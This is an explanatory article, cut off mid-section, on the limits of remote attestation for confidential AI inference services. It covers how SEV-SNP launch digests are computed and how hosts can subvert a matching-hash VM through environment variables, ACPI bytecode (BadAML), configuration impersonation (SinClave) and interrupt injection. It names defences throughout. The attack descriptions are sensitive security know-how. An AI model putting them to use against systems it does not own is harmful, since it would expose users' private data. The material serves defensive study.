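# What a matching hash proves: the limits of load-time measurement as assurance of how an AI service behaves while it runs

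## What is measured when an AI service starts, and what does a matching hash prove?

Confidential computing is a group of processor features that protect a running program from the computer it runs on. Normally, whoever controls a server can read and change everything in its memory. These features protect the memory of a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can share a physical server with others. The processor encrypts that memory, keeps the key to itself, and stops the rest of the server from altering the contents. AMD's version is called SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging), and Intel's is called TDX (Trust Domain Extensions). An AI company can run a chatbot inside such a machine to hide users' questions from the cloud provider, and possibly from the AI company's own staff.

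Encryption does not show which program is running on the protected machine. It would equally protect a server that forwards every conversation to an advertiser. The hardware therefore also hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash so that someone elsewhere can check what started, a process called remote attestation. How much a user learns from a successful check depends on what was hashed.

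### One connection, from the user's side

Suppose a user types a question about a blood test into a chat app. The app doesn't send the question until it has checked what is running on the server.

A confidential virtual machine (confidential VM), whose memory the processor encrypts and guards, is at the other end. The host is the physical computer, its management software and the people who operate it. SEV-SNP treats the host as an attacker, even though the host allocates the VM's memory, copies in its software, schedules it and carries its network traffic. In *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), Asad, McClurg and Woodhead call this a worst-case assumption, not a comment on any particular cloud provider.

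The host copies the software into the VM's memory, but the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, hashes it on the way. A hash function takes data of any length and produces a short value of fixed length; SHA-384, which AMD uses, produces 48 bytes. Changing one bit of the input gives an unrelated output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output, so if two hashes match, the inputs almost certainly match too. A measurement is a hash of code or data that is taken at load time and kept where later software cannot rewrite it. The launch digest is the single measurement that the Secure Processor computes over the VM's initial memory.

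When the app connects, software inside the VM generates a key pair for the encrypted connection and passes a hash of the public key to the Secure Processor. The Secure Processor returns a hardware-signed attestation report, about a kilobyte long, containing the launch digest, the hash of the key and some facts about the platform. The VM forwards the report to the app, which acts as the verifier. The app checks the signature against AMD's certificates, compares the launch digest with a reference value (the expected hash, which someone published or approved beforehand), and confirms that the report contains the hash of this connection's public key. If all three checks pass, the app sends the question.

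These are the fields that matter most to a verifier:

| Field in the report | Who supplies it | What the verifier does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement (48 bytes) | Secure Processor, during launch | Compares it with the reference value |
| Report data (64 bytes) | Software inside the VM, at each request | Looks for the hash of the connection key, often combined with a random number of its own that exposes a replayed report |
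| Host data (32 bytes) | Host, once, at launch | Ignores it, or compares it with an expected value |
| Policy | Host, at launch; the firmware enforces it | Rejects the report if the policy allows debugging, which would let the host read the VM's memory |
| Firmware version | Secure Processor | Rejects anything below a minimum |
| Privilege level | Secure Processor | Checks which layer of software in the VM asked for the report |
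| Platform information | Secure Processor | Checks that certain protections are active |
| Chip identifier | Secure Processor | Uses it to fetch the certificate for that chip |

The signing key is specific to one chip and firmware version. The Secure Processor derives it from a secret that the factory fused into the chip, and AMD issues a certificate for it that chains through an intermediate key to AMD's root key. Asad and colleagues advise shipping a copy of the root key with the app, because an app that fetches it over the network could accept a fake one. They also point out that verifying the signature alone shows only that genuine AMD hardware produced the report, and the hardware could have been running any software.

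### How the processor computes the launch digest

A virtual machine's memory comes in pages of 4 kilobytes. The host hands the initial pages to the Secure Processor one after another, and for each page the firmware replaces the digest with a new one. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) gives the rule, which in simplified notation is:

```
new digest = SHA-384( old digest ‖ page hash ‖ page type ‖ permissions ‖ address )
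```

The sign ‖ means joining end to end, and the digest starts at zero. The full input is a 112-byte record. The old digest and the SHA-384 hash of the page take 48 bytes each, and the page's address in the VM's memory takes eight. The other eight bytes hold the record's length, the page type, a flag for migration between machines, and the permissions that determine whether less privileged software layers in the VM may read, write or execute the page. A host may also supply memory in 2-megabyte pages. The firmware then computes the digest as if it had received 512 small pages in sequence, so page size does not affect the result.

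A toy version with simple arithmetic in place of SHA-384 shows what the chaining does. Suppose each step multiplies the old digest by 7, adds three times the page's content, adds the page's address, and keeps the last two digits. The digest starts at 0, and pages A, B and C contain the numbers 5, 8 and 2 at addresses 1, 2 and 3. After page A, the digest is 0 + 15 + 1 = 16. Page B gives 112 + 24 + 2 = 138, so the digest becomes 38. Page C gives 266 + 6 + 3 = 275, so the final digest is 75.

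| What the host loads, in order | After one page | After two | Final digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at 1, B at 2, C at 3 | 16 | 38 | 75 |
| A at 2, B at 1, C at 3 | 17 | 44 | 17 |
| B at 2, A at 1, C at 3 | 26 | 98 | 95 |

Swapping the addresses of A and B produces a different program, because a processor that starts at address 1 now starts with B. The digest changes from 75 to 17. If the rule hashed only the contents, the swap would not change the digest, because the same three pages arrive in the same order.

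Loading B before A is a stranger case. Every page still ends up at its usual address, so the finished memory is identical, and yet the digest comes out as 95. A mismatch therefore need not mean different software. The host may just have loaded the right pages in an order that the person who computed the reference value did not expect. That is the cost of folding each digest into the next, which is also what prevents a host from slipping in an extra page and leaving no trace of it. (The toy rule is trivial to cheat: keep adjusting C until the last number comes out right. With SHA-384 nobody knows how to do that.)

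AMD defines six usable page types, and the firmware hashes the contents of only two: ordinary pages, and pages that hold a virtual processor's initial state, including the address of its first instruction. The other four are pages full of zeroes, pages that the host declares unmeasured, a page of secret keys that the firmware writes for the VM, and the CPUID page. For these, the firmware enters zero in place of the page hash. The digest still includes each page's type and address, so a host cannot relabel a measured page as unmeasured without changing the digest.

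The launch digest covers the existence and location of a CPUID page, but not the values on it. Software uses the CPUID instruction to ask the processor what features it has. In a virtual machine the host provides the answers, and a bad answer can put the VM in an insecure state. AMD's specification sets the page hash for this type of page to zero, so the values don't affect the digest. Asad and colleagues are unclear on this, describing the page as part of the launch measurement in one passage and writing in another that its contents are excluded.

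The protection comes from a separate check by the Secure Processor's firmware, which examines each entry before accepting the CPUID page and refuses the page if an entry would be unsafe. This check covers only the standard and extended ranges of CPUID functions. According to *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, the VM gets the page's address from its boot firmware, which the digest covers, so the host cannot direct the VM to some other table. The digest does not cover the CPUID values themselves, so two machines with the same launch digest can have received different values.

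### Registers that stay open after launch

The launch digest is final once the VM starts to run, so nothing that happens later can alter it. This makes it dependable, but it also means the digest does not cover anything that loads afterwards.

Other designs add registers that stay open. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in most PCs that software can also emulate, has a bank of them. Intel TDX has a fixed measurement of the initial memory, much like AMD's, and beside it four runtime registers for each protected machine. Software cannot simply write a value into such a register. It can only extend it:

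```
R := H(R ‖ m)
```

R is the register's current value, m is the measurement of the new item and H is the hash function. This is the same chaining as in the launch digest, with fewer inputs. If the register starts at zero and the boot software extends it with m₁ and then m₂, it holds H(H(0 ‖ m₁) ‖ m₂). A verifier cannot recover the items from that value, so software also keeps a log of them. The verifier recomputes the chain from the log and compares the result with the register value in the signed report. The log can be stored on an untrusted disk because any edit to it makes the comparison fail.

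All of this depends on each program hashing the next one and extending the register with that hash before starting it. If the next program is malicious, its hash is already in the register and no operation can remove it. But the program can then add any entries, so later entries are only as reliable as the software that made them.

SEV-SNP has no runtime registers. An operator who wants them can run an emulated TPM inside the VM, in a layer more privileged than the operating system. The Secure Processor hashes that layer at launch, so the launch digest covers the emulator, whose registers then record later measurements.

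### What direct boot covers and what it leaves out

Attested Linux services commonly use direct boot, in which the host passes a kernel straight to the VM instead of having the VM load one from a disk. According to Asad and colleagues, the launch digest then covers the boot firmware, the Linux kernel, the initial ramdisk (a small temporary file system with the programs that find and mount the real disk), the kernel command line (a line of start-up options) and the initial processor state.

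Some of that coverage is indirect. Many hosts run virtual machines with QEMU, whose documentation for the older SEV generation describes a digest that covers the firmware, the initial processor state, and a table of hashes for the kernel, ramdisk and command line. SEV-SNP launches follow the same pattern. Once the firmware runs, it hashes the kernel supplied by the host and rejects it if the result doesn't match the table. The digest therefore covers the kernel only because the firmware, which it covers directly, makes this check. Most of the useful coverage in an attested service works like this, with each stage checking the next.

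The digest does not cover disks that the VM mounts later, anything it downloads, or any change to its memory once it runs. Most of what distinguishes an AI service is in those places, since a plain Linux kernel and ramdisk contain no inference code, weights or system prompt.

The launch digest can cover a whole disk if the builder adds a single hash to the kernel command line. To compute it, the builder splits the disk into blocks of 4 kilobytes, hashes each one, packs the hashes into new blocks, and repeats the process until one root hash remains. Each hash is 32 bytes, so 128 fit in a block. A disk of 10 gigabytes has about 2.6 million data blocks, and the levels of hashes above them take up 20,480 blocks, then 160, then 2, then 1. A part of Linux named dm-verity checks each block against this tree when the kernel reads it and returns an error if the block doesn't match, so the machine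 doesn't have to hash all 10 gigabytes at every start. If an attacker changes one byte of the disk, reading that block fails. If the attacker also replaces the root hash on the command line, the launch digest no longer matches.

The disk has to be read-only, so logs, caches and updates are stored elsewhere, usually where the hash doesn't cover them. The programs in the ramdisk must also enforce the root hash. If they fall back on an ordinary mount when dm-verity reports an error, the root hash on the command line doesn't restrict what the disk can contain.

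### An inference service, item by item

Suppose an operator builds a chatbot service this way, using an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 140 gigabytes, or about 34 million memory pages, which is far too much to put through the launch procedure. The operator must therefore store the weights on a disk and decide how to tie them to the digest.

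| Item | What pins it, if the builder takes care | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Boot firmware | Launch digest, directly | Always covered |
| Kernel, initial ramdisk, command line | Launch digest, through the table of hashes that the firmware checks | The firmware starts whatever kernel the host supplies |
| Root disk | Root hash on the command line | The host can swap the disk and the digest stays the same |
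| Server code and its libraries | The same root hash, if the code is on the root disk | Code that the VM downloads at start-up has no hash in the report |
| Weights | A second root hash on the command line, or a hash inside the server code that the server compares before loading | Any weights file in the right format will load |
| Settings, such as the system prompt and logging switches | The root hash, if they are in a file on the root disk; or the host data field, if the VM compares its settings with it and the verifier checks it too | Settings from the host or the network are an unmeasured input |
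| GPU firmware | No hash in the processor's report; the GPU signs a report of its own with measurements of its firmware | The verifier learns nothing about the GPU |

An unmeasured input is anything the machine reads that no reported hash covers. With direct boot alone, everything from the root disk downwards is unmeasured. Two services could therefore have the same launch digest even if one runs the advertised model and keeps no records while the other runs a cheaper model and stores every conversation.

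### Where the reference value comes from

A 48-byte launch digest doesn't show which of these steps a builder took. It becomes informative when someone has already worked out which software produces it.

Asad and colleagues point to a tool, sev-snp-measure, that computes the expected digest from the firmware, kernel, ramdisk, command line and number of virtual processors. Each virtual processor has its own page of initial state in the chain, so the same software gives different digests on machines with 8 and 16 virtual processors. The operator therefore has to publish a list of digests. An outsider who wants to recompute a digest from source code must reproduce every component byte for byte. One timestamp in a binary, or one library whose version the builder did not fix, changes the digest. A user who cannot repeat the build has to trust the publisher about which software the digest represents.

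The values also have to be published in some format. *CoRIM profile for AMD SEV-SNP attestation report* (Glaze, 2024) proposed a standard one to the Internet Engineering Task Force, but the draft expired in February 2025.

SEV-SNP lets verifiers avoid keeping long lists of accepted digests. The owner of the software can sign the expected digest and give the signed statement to the host before launch. At the end of the launch, the Secure Processor compares the digest it has computed with the signed one and refuses to start the VM if they differ. The attestation report then contains a hash of the owner's key, and a verifier can accept any software whose owner's key is on its list. The operator no longer has to update every user's app with each new release, but the user now learns who approved the software instead of which software it is. A less trustworthy version signed by the same operator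 would pass the same check.

### The statements a match supports

An app that has made all these checks against a specific reference value can assert the following:

1. A genuine AMD processor, with firmware at or above the required version, signed this report.
2. That processor launched a confidential VM with debugging off, from the pages, addresses and initial processor state behind the reference value. For pages outside the two hashed types, this extends to type and address only.
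3. Software at the reported privilege level in that VM asked for the report and chose the 64 bytes of report data.
4. If the VM has since started a kernel or read from a disk that the builder tied to the digest, it got the contents that the builder hashed.

The second statement assumes that SHA-384 is secure and that whoever computed the reference value used the software the user has in mind. The fourth assumes that the boot firmware and the kernel make their comparisons correctly. To conclude from the third that the user's question goes to this machine, the app must also assume that the private key never leaves the VM and that the connection ends there. That inference can fail. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden in which none of seven ways of tying a report to a connection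 stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to another machine. All four statements are about which software started, not whether it is any good.

All of them also assume that the hardware enforces its rules and keeps its signing keys secret, and in 2026 researchers broke that assumption several times. On first-generation SEV-SNP chips, Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to extract the secret behind a chip's signing keys. Their attack, BadFuse, lets a host forge valid reports for any firmware version. AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack builds on a flaw it had already disclosed, and AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* dates the fix to 2021. That is not very reassuring, because a malicious host can reinstall the old firmware, take the secret, and sign as if the newest version were running. Demanding a minimum version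 therefore does not help on those chips, and a cautious verifier would refuse them. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, in *FABRICKED*, forged reports by having the host's start-up firmware misroute the Secure Processor's writes to memory. Updates do work against this attack, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists the firmware version to demand for each chip family. Related attacks followed from XCA, a family of attacks on the chip's internal wiring, in *BreakFAST* (2026), *Staleus* (2026) and *Mior* (2026). For Mior, AMD planned to give server makers platform firmware only in December, according to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, forged reports from Intel's TDX with a cheap circuit board that someone with brief access to the server can plug in beside the memory. AMD's threat model for SEV-SNP excludes invasive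 physical attacks, but as Asad and colleagues observe, the company with physical access to the machine is typically the host that the design treats as untrusted.

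## How can configuration supplied by the host change a machine whose hash matches?

A host can change what a confidential VM does without compromising the hardware or altering any hashed page, because the measured software reads settings as it starts. The host supplies some of those settings, and a harmful one can do as much damage as a harmful program.

### Why some data has to come from the host

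WhatsApp Private Processing is a Meta service that runs AI features, such as message summaries, on chats that Meta's servers otherwise cannot read. It uses confidential VMs on AMD processors, and these VMs read a disk image that the host attaches at start-up. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) lists the files that the VMs copied from this image. The files include the machine's network address, a table of host names, time-server settings, certificates for connections inside Meta, AMD's certificate for that chip, and a signed proof that the launch digest is in a public log.

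Many of these files differ from machine to machine, and some expire. If the builder put them in the hashed image, every machine would have its own digest. An operator with 500 servers would publish 500 digests, and monthly certificate renewals would raise that to 6,000 a year even if the software never changed. An app could store a list that long, but an outsider comparing two digests can't tell whether the machines behind them differ by a network address or by a back door.

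Some data could not go into the image. The log proof covers the launch digest, so adding the proof to the image would change the digest and invalidate the proof. Secrets don't belong there either, because the host copies the initial pages into the VM and can read them while doing so.

Builders therefore leave such data out of the hash and must then make sure that a hostile version can do no harm.

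### A settings file that could load a program

Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to examine Private Processing before launch. Six consultants worked on it in February 2025, with access to the source code and to running machines. They counted Meta's own engineers among the possible attackers. They reported 28 issues and rated eight of them high severity. The report dates from August 2025, and the firm discussed it in April 2026 in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*.

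One of the high-severity findings, TOB-WAPI-13, concerns a file on the host's disk image that set environment variables, named settings a program receives when it starts. A small service that forwards monitoring data took its variables from this file. The service needed only a few, but Linux would have accepted any variable in the file, including LD_PRELOAD.

LD_PRELOAD holds the path of a library, which Linux loads into a program ahead of the program's own libraries. Developers use it to replace functions while debugging. Here, a host could have used it to run its own code inside the VM. The host could have delivered the library on the same disk image, because the VM copied every file in the log-proof folder whose name had the right ending. The monitoring service ran as root, the account with unlimited rights, so the library would have too. According to Hess and colleagues, the library could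 then have replaced the main server with a copy that sent users' data out through the logs.

Attestation would still have succeeded, because the Secure Processor completes the launch digest before the VM opens the disk image, and no later measurement covered the image. A user's app would have received a genuine report with the expected digest, from a VM whose hashed start-up scripts had run as written. The attacker in the auditors' scenario is an engineer who has a login on the host and swaps one file.

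Meta fixed this before launch. The VM now accepts only a fixed set of variable names from the file, and each value can have at most 50 characters, all of them letters, digits, dots, underscores or dashes. A full path to a library contains slashes, so the VM would reject it even under a permitted name. Trail of Bits' public summary describes the fix partly as a check for dangerous variables such as LD_PRELOAD. The fixed list in the report is stronger because it also blocks dangerous variables that nobody thought of. For the long term, the auditors advised Meta to stop passing outside data through environment variables and to use configuration files that only the intended program reads.

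### A hardware list that contains a program

An operating system needs a record of how much memory, how many processors, and which devices the machine has. On most servers, it reads this from tables in a format called ACPI (Advanced Configuration and Power Interface). For a virtual machine, the host's software creates the tables to match the machine it has set up and passes them to the boot firmware, which passes them to the kernel.

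Some of these tables are plain lists, but others contain programs in a bytecode called AML (ACPI Machine Language). The kernel runs these programs with a built-in interpreter, for example to initialise a device. AML is a full programming language and can read and write any physical memory address. This was no concern on ordinary servers, because the host could already read and write the memory of its virtual machines.

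In a confidential VM, the same arrangement gives an untrusted host a way to run code in the kernel. Memory encryption doesn't prevent this, because the interpreter runs inside the VM. When AML reads an encrypted page, the processor decrypts it as it would for any other kernel code. The launch digest doesn't change, because the tables are not part of the initial memory that the Secure Processor hashes.

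Trail of Bits found that Private Processing was vulnerable to this and recorded the flaw as TOB-WAPI-17, again with high severity. In a test, Hess and colleagues had the host add a table that defined a fake device. The device's start-up routine wrote a marker value to a chosen memory address, and they then found the value there from inside the VM. A malicious host could have used the same method to run code in the VM after the app had checked the VM's measurement.

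Meta replaced the boot firmware with one based on Stage0, from the open-source project Oak. The hashed launch data now includes the expected hash of the AML tables, and the firmware checks the host's tables against it. According to the report, tampering with the tables leaves the measurement unchanged and the firmware detects the mismatch, although the summary from Trail of Bits says that tampering changes the measurement. Users therefore rely on the firmware to check the tables correctly, as they do for the kernel and the ramdisk in direct boot. The public log shows the hashes of the tables, and the auditors recommended that Meta publish the tables themselves so that outsiders could read them.

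### BadAML

Takekoshi, Mori and colleagues had presented this type of attack at the Black Hat Europe conference before the audit began, in *AML Injection Attacks on Confidential VMs* (2024). Their full paper, *BadAML* (2025), won a Distinguished Paper Award at the ACM CCS security conference.

Their main claim is that the attack applies broadly, because nearly every server system supports ACPI, whereas earlier attacks on confidential VMs depended on a particular processor or operating system. They built working exploits for both Linux and Windows.

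The Linux exploit also shows that a VM can pass a correct hash check at start-up and still run code that the builder never hashed. With direct boot, the firmware confirms that the initial ramdisk is the one the builder hashed. The kernel then starts and, before using the ramdisk, runs the host's AML, which overwrites part of the ramdisk's start-up script in memory. When the kernel runs the altered script, the script opens a root shell on the VM's serial port, where the host can type commands.

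*Reproducing and mitigating BadAML* (Meyer, 2026) describes the gaps in the demonstration. The researchers rented their VMs from cloud companies and did not control the hosts, so they loaded the malicious table from inside the VM, through a Linux feature for updating ACPI tables. They also used memory addresses they had looked up beforehand and an uncompressed ramdisk.

Meyer works on Contrast, a product from Edgeless Systems that runs each group of containers in its own confidential VM. He controlled the host and could carry out the whole attack from there. His version searched the VM's encrypted memory for a 16-megabyte marker file, which he had planted for it to find, and overwrote the file's first four bytes. He too had turned off compression. The test proves that a host can write to memory that the hardware is supposed to protect from it. An attacker facing an unmodified image would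 still have to find something worth overwriting.

A security advisory for Contrast followed in March 2026, and Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-29914* (2026) rates its severity at 8.4 out of 10. Corgea's *Contrast BadAML injection allows arbitrary code execution* lists Contrast's SEV-SNP platforms as affected, including the one with GPUs, and its Intel TDX platform as unaffected. On TDX, the firmware hashes the ACPI tables and extends a runtime register with the result, so a malicious table changes that register's value in the signed report. TDX does not stop the table from running, so the exemption holds only if the verifier compares the register with an expected value.

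### Four ways to deal with a hostile table

Turning ACPI off would end the attack but, as Meyer points out, would leave the VM unable to shut down normally or to recognise additional processors and many devices. A builder could put fixed tables in the firmware, but then the VM could not use devices that the host assigns at start-up, and Contrast needs those devices.

Measuring the tables keeps ACPI working but gives the verifier more to do. The tables vary with the amount of memory, the number of processors and the devices, so the verifier needs a reference value for each combination. Alternatively, the VM can send the full tables with the report, and the verifier can inspect the bytecode. Meyer rejected reference values because auditors would have to review every variant, and rejected inspecting the bytecode because it needs a lot of new code. Takekoshi and colleagues ask who would audit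 tables from an untrusted cloud, and how. Measuring the tables suits an operator such as Meta, which runs its own servers and can limit the number of variants, better than it suits a product that customers install on many kinds of machine.

According to Meyer, AMD recommends measuring or sanitising the tables and points to an emulated TPM and to COCONUT-SVSM, software that can provide one. In July 2026, he considered COCONUT-SVSM unready for production, and cloud companies generally did not offer it.

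Meyer also tried having the firmware check the tables and reject bad ones. The plain lists were easy to check because they have a fixed format. For the bytecode, his prototype allowed only the memory regions that normal tables had used and blocked instructions that load further tables. He gave up on this approach because the rules became complicated, the list of regions needed upkeep, and the host's software could still rewrite a table after the check, through a mechanism that fills in addresses.

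The remaining defence is to let the kernel run the host's AML bytecode but limit what it can reach. Takekoshi and colleagues do this with an AML sandbox. A confidential VM already marks each memory page as either private, meaning encrypted, or shared with the host for input and output. The sandbox checks this marking whenever the bytecode tries to read or write memory, and blocks access to private pages. Legitimate AML controls hardware and doesn't need those pages. The sandbox stopped the attack in tests on 18 configurations of cloud VMs from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, which covered Linux and Windows on AMD and Intel processors. Legitimate bytecode touched only shared memory in these tests.

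The sandbox adds 14.7% to the time of each memory access by the AML bytecode on Linux and 75.8% on Windows. The total delay is small because AML makes few accesses, most of them during start-up. If a Windows machine made 10,000 accesses of one microsecond each, the sandbox would add less than eight milliseconds in total. The VM's other memory accesses don't pass through the sandbox.

Maintenance is the larger burden. The Linux version is 396 lines of C inside the kernel's AML interpreter, and someone has to keep those lines working with each new kernel. The Windows version patches Microsoft's binary. Edgeless Systems wrote a simpler Linux version for Contrast and applies it to its own kernel. In *ACPI*, Foing proposed a similar guard for the main Linux kernel in April 2026, which would have made it available to everyone. Two months later, the mailing-list archive showed no reply or merge.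 It is unclear what happened to the proposal after that, and Contrast was still carrying its own patch at the end of July.

The sandbox still lets the host's bytecode run and access shared memory, but this gains the host nothing because it already controls that memory. The host can also still describe the hardware falsely, which the kernel has to handle some other way because the sandbox protects only the contents of private memory. The sandbox is part of the kernel, so when a VM's launch digest covers the kernel, a verifier can accept only digests for kernels that include the sandbox.

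### A genuine program that works for the attacker

In these attacks the host gets foreign code into the machine. The host doesn't need such an attack if the machine runs a program that loads other programs, because that program's configuration decides what it runs. *SinClave* (Gregor, Krahn and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of the Python interpreter, which runs much AI software. If the measurement covers only the interpreter, an inference server and a program that steals data have the same hash.

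They worked with Intel SGX, an older technology that protects a single program in an area of memory called an enclave, instead of a whole virtual machine. An operator rents a server, starts a Python enclave on it, and has a verifier send the enclave its configuration and secrets once it has passed attestation. The attack goes like this:

1. The attacker, who controls the server, starts the same Python enclave but configures it to load a small program of their own. This program requests attestation reports and puts any data the attacker likes into them. The enclave's measurement is correct, because it covers only the interpreter.
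2. A second program, outside any enclave, connects to the verifier and pretends to be the operator's enclave.
3. The verifier wants a report that contains the hash of the key for this connection. The second program gets one from the first.
4. The report has a genuine signature, the right measurement and the right key hash, so the verifier sends the configuration, including the key to the operator's encrypted files.

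This attack does not break the hardware or exploit a memory bug. On SCONE, a framework for running existing programs in enclaves, the impersonating program was 75 lines of code and the Python program behind it was 109 lines. Gregor and colleagues also attacked Node.js on SCONE, and Python on a second framework, SGX-LKL.

An SGX-LKL enclave accepted its configuration only once, and only from the holder of a key that the user supplied at the start. But the host passed that key to the enclave, and the measurement did not cover it. The attacker started the enclave with a different key and could then configure it without changing the hash.

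Gregor and colleagues conclude that a measurement must be complete, covering everything that determines how the program behaves, including its files and settings, and fresh, reflecting the program's current behaviour. A new report can still contain an outdated measurement, because the hardware reports the one taken at start-up even after the configuration has changed the program. Replaying old reports is a separate attack. They say that AMD's and Intel's confidential VMs have a similar weakness when they load data or libraries from the host after start-up, though all the demonstrations were on SGX. For a confidential VM, the attack would need an image that lets the host choose what runs. If the root disk and the server's settings are tied to the launch digest, the attacker has far fewer options.

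### Putting the configurer in the hash

Gregor and colleagues' solution, SinClave, hashes the identity of the party that is allowed to supply the configuration. Hashing the configuration itself would make the measurement complete, but they wanted operators to be able to change settings freely and keep secrets in them.

Before an enclave starts, the verifier issues a single-use random token. The server adds a page with the token and the verifier's identity to the enclave. The processor measures this page like any other, so no other enclave has the same measurement. Once running, the enclave accepts configuration only from the verifier named on the page. An attacker who names a different verifier changes the measurement, and one who tries to reuse a token fails because the verifier tracks which tokens have been used.

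The verifier still has to know which measurement to expect, and it doesn't need to hash the whole program again. SHA-256, the hash function that SGX uses, works through its input in blocks of 64 bytes and carries a short internal state from one block to the next. Someone hashes the common software once and saves the state S just before the final step. For each new enclave the verifier continues from there, in simplified notation:

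```
expected measurement = finish( update( S, token ‖ verifier identity ) )
```

The final step takes 32 microseconds. Fetching the token and the other start-up data adds about 26 milliseconds to each start. SinClave added 1.03% to the running time of a simple Python program, 2.49% to image classification and 13.2% to training a small image model in PyTorch.

These drawbacks are modest for an operator who wants to send secrets to a rented server, but the design suits a public chatbot less well. Each machine has its own measurement, so a user's app can't check it against a published value. The app must either recompute the measurement from the saved state and the contents of the extra page or leave the checking to the operator's verifier. Even then, the measurement identifies who configured the server but not what the configuration is, which is little help to a user who distrusts the operator.

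The host data field in SEV-SNP's report suits a public service better, since its 32 bytes hold exactly one SHA-256 hash. An operator can publish its settings file and have the host enter the file's hash at launch. Software in the VM then hashes the file it received and refuses to start if the two hashes differ. A dishonest host can enter the hash of a different file, but the user's app will detect the wrong value in the report. The launch digest stays the same when the settings change, so an outsider can tell a change of settings from a change of software. But the app needs a second list of accepted values, and someone has to read the settings behind each of them.

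### Input that arrives while the machine runs

The inputs described so far all arrive when a machine or program starts, so a builder could in principle hash them. Interrupts keep arriving for as long as the machine runs. An interrupt makes the processor pause its current program and run a piece of kernel code called a handler, for example when a network packet arrives. In a virtual machine, the host delivers many of these interrupts and can deliver false ones.

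*Heckler* (2024), by researchers at ETH Zurich, exploited an interrupt that older Linux programs use to request a service from the kernel. When the host injects this interrupt, the kernel responds to a request that the running program never made and changes a value the program was using. The researchers timed the injection to bypass the password checks in OpenSSH, a standard program for remote access, and sudo, which grants root rights. On SEV-SNP, the VM could not tell where an interrupt had come from.

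A companion attack, WeSee, works only on AMD. It fakes the signal that makes a VM's kernel exchange data with the host. In an example on the researchers' site, Ahoi Attacks, a program compares a user's key with a stored one. The host injects the signal between two instructions, and the kernel overwrites the stored key with one the host chose. According to SecurityWeek's *Confidential VMs Hacked via New Ahoi Attacks*, WeSee also extracted encryption keys for network connections, disabled firewall rules and opened a root shell.

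AMD attributed the fault to Linux, and the researchers said that Intel agreed. Linux developers released patches, so a verifier can at least require a kernel that has them. AMD also said that its processors have features to block such injections, but Linux did not support them at the time. No reference value could have helped, because the harmful input doesn't exist until the host sends it, which leaves only validation and confinement as defenses.

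### Choosing a remedy for each input

Trail of Bits advises developers to treat all data outside the measurement as potentially hostile. How to do that depends on the input:

| Remedy | Inputs it suits | Cost | What the host can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the input | ACPI tables, where the operator has few types of machine | A reference value for each variant, and someone to audit it | Choose among the approved variants |
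| Bind its hash into a separate field of the report | Settings that change more often than the software | A second list of accepted values, and a comparison inside the VM | Choose among the approved settings |
| Validate it | Addresses, names and other short values | Checking code for each format | Supply false values that pass the check |
| Confine it | Bytecode and interrupts | Changes to the kernel or hardware support, and some lost speed | Anything within the limits |

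Some inputs hardly need a remedy, because someone other than the host signs them. AMD signs the chip's certificate, and Cloudflare, which monitors Meta's public log, signs the log proofs. A host can withhold these or supply old ones, but it can't forge them. Meta dealt with old proofs by making them expire, after three weeks for VM images.

A time server's address is harder to validate, because the VM can check that the address has the right format and still get the wrong time from the server. To rule that out, the operator would have to hard-code the address in the measured image or use time servers that sign their answers.

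Each of these remedies also depends on code in the VM, and Private Processing had mistakes in that code too. The script that copied files from the host's disk image worked from a list with one file name per line. A file name can contain a line break, and the copying program would have read such a name as two files, one of which the builder had never approved. Hess and colleagues recorded this as informational because, in that version, the program could only copy the extra file to a harmless place. Meta rewrote the script.

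Meta's digest for model weights and prompts had a similar flaw. It covered the contents of the files, in alphabetical order of their names, but not the names themselves. An engineer could rename files without changing the digest, as long as the order stayed the same, and make the server read one file in place of another. AMD's launch digest prevents this kind of swap by including page addresses. Meta left the issue open, arguing that these files cannot run code on the VM. But a file can do harm without running code, as a prompt in the wrong place could.

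The auditors also found that the check on these files could fail without anyone noticing, because the main server did not depend on its result. Meta added the dependency, and in a test the server did not start after a failed check.

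## What happens to code that is loaded after the measurement?

An AI server loads most of its code, including the Python interpreter, the web server and the libraries that run the model, after the processor has finished computing the launch digest. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026) sorts attestation into four levels: the processor, its firmware, the VM's kernel, and all the software above the kernel. According to the paper, the most basic attestation of confidential VMs concentrates on the processor and firmware and describes only the launch. That is a poor fit for a full virtual machine, because it keeps loading drivers and programs as long as it runs.

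A measurement can still cover code that is loaded after it. If a root hash ties the root disk to the launch digest, dm-verity checks a library on that disk whenever the kernel reads it, so a verifier knows as much about the library as about the kernel. This check doesn't cover code that comes from somewhere else or was never in a file.

### How a running server gains code

Ordinary programs can run instructions only from memory pages that have execute permission, which the Linux kernel grants. Mao and Chang (2026), in *PS-UIE*, name three common paths to this permission:

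1. `execve` starts a new program. The kernel makes the program's code executable, along with the code of the dynamic loader, a helper that finds the libraries the program needs.
2. `mmap` maps a file into memory, and a program can request execute permission at the same time. Shared libraries, which are files of compiled code for other programs to use, normally arrive this way.
3. `mprotect` changes the permissions of memory that a program already has. A program can fill some memory with data and then make it executable.

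An inference server gains code along these paths and along several others:

| What the server gains | Example | How it comes to run |
|---|---|---|
| A new program | A helper that converts images | `execve` |
| A shared library or plug-in | The library that multiplies matrices | `mmap` with execute permission |
| Machine code made in memory | The output of a just-in-time (JIT) compiler, which produces code while the program runs | Often `mprotect`, on memory with no file behind it |
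| A Python source file | A package that the server imports | The interpreter reads it as data |
| A model file with instructions in it | Weights in Python's pickle format | Python reads it as data |
| A kernel module | The GPU driver | A separate system call loads it into the kernel |
| An eBPF program | A small network filter that runs inside the kernel | A process passes it to the kernel through another system call |

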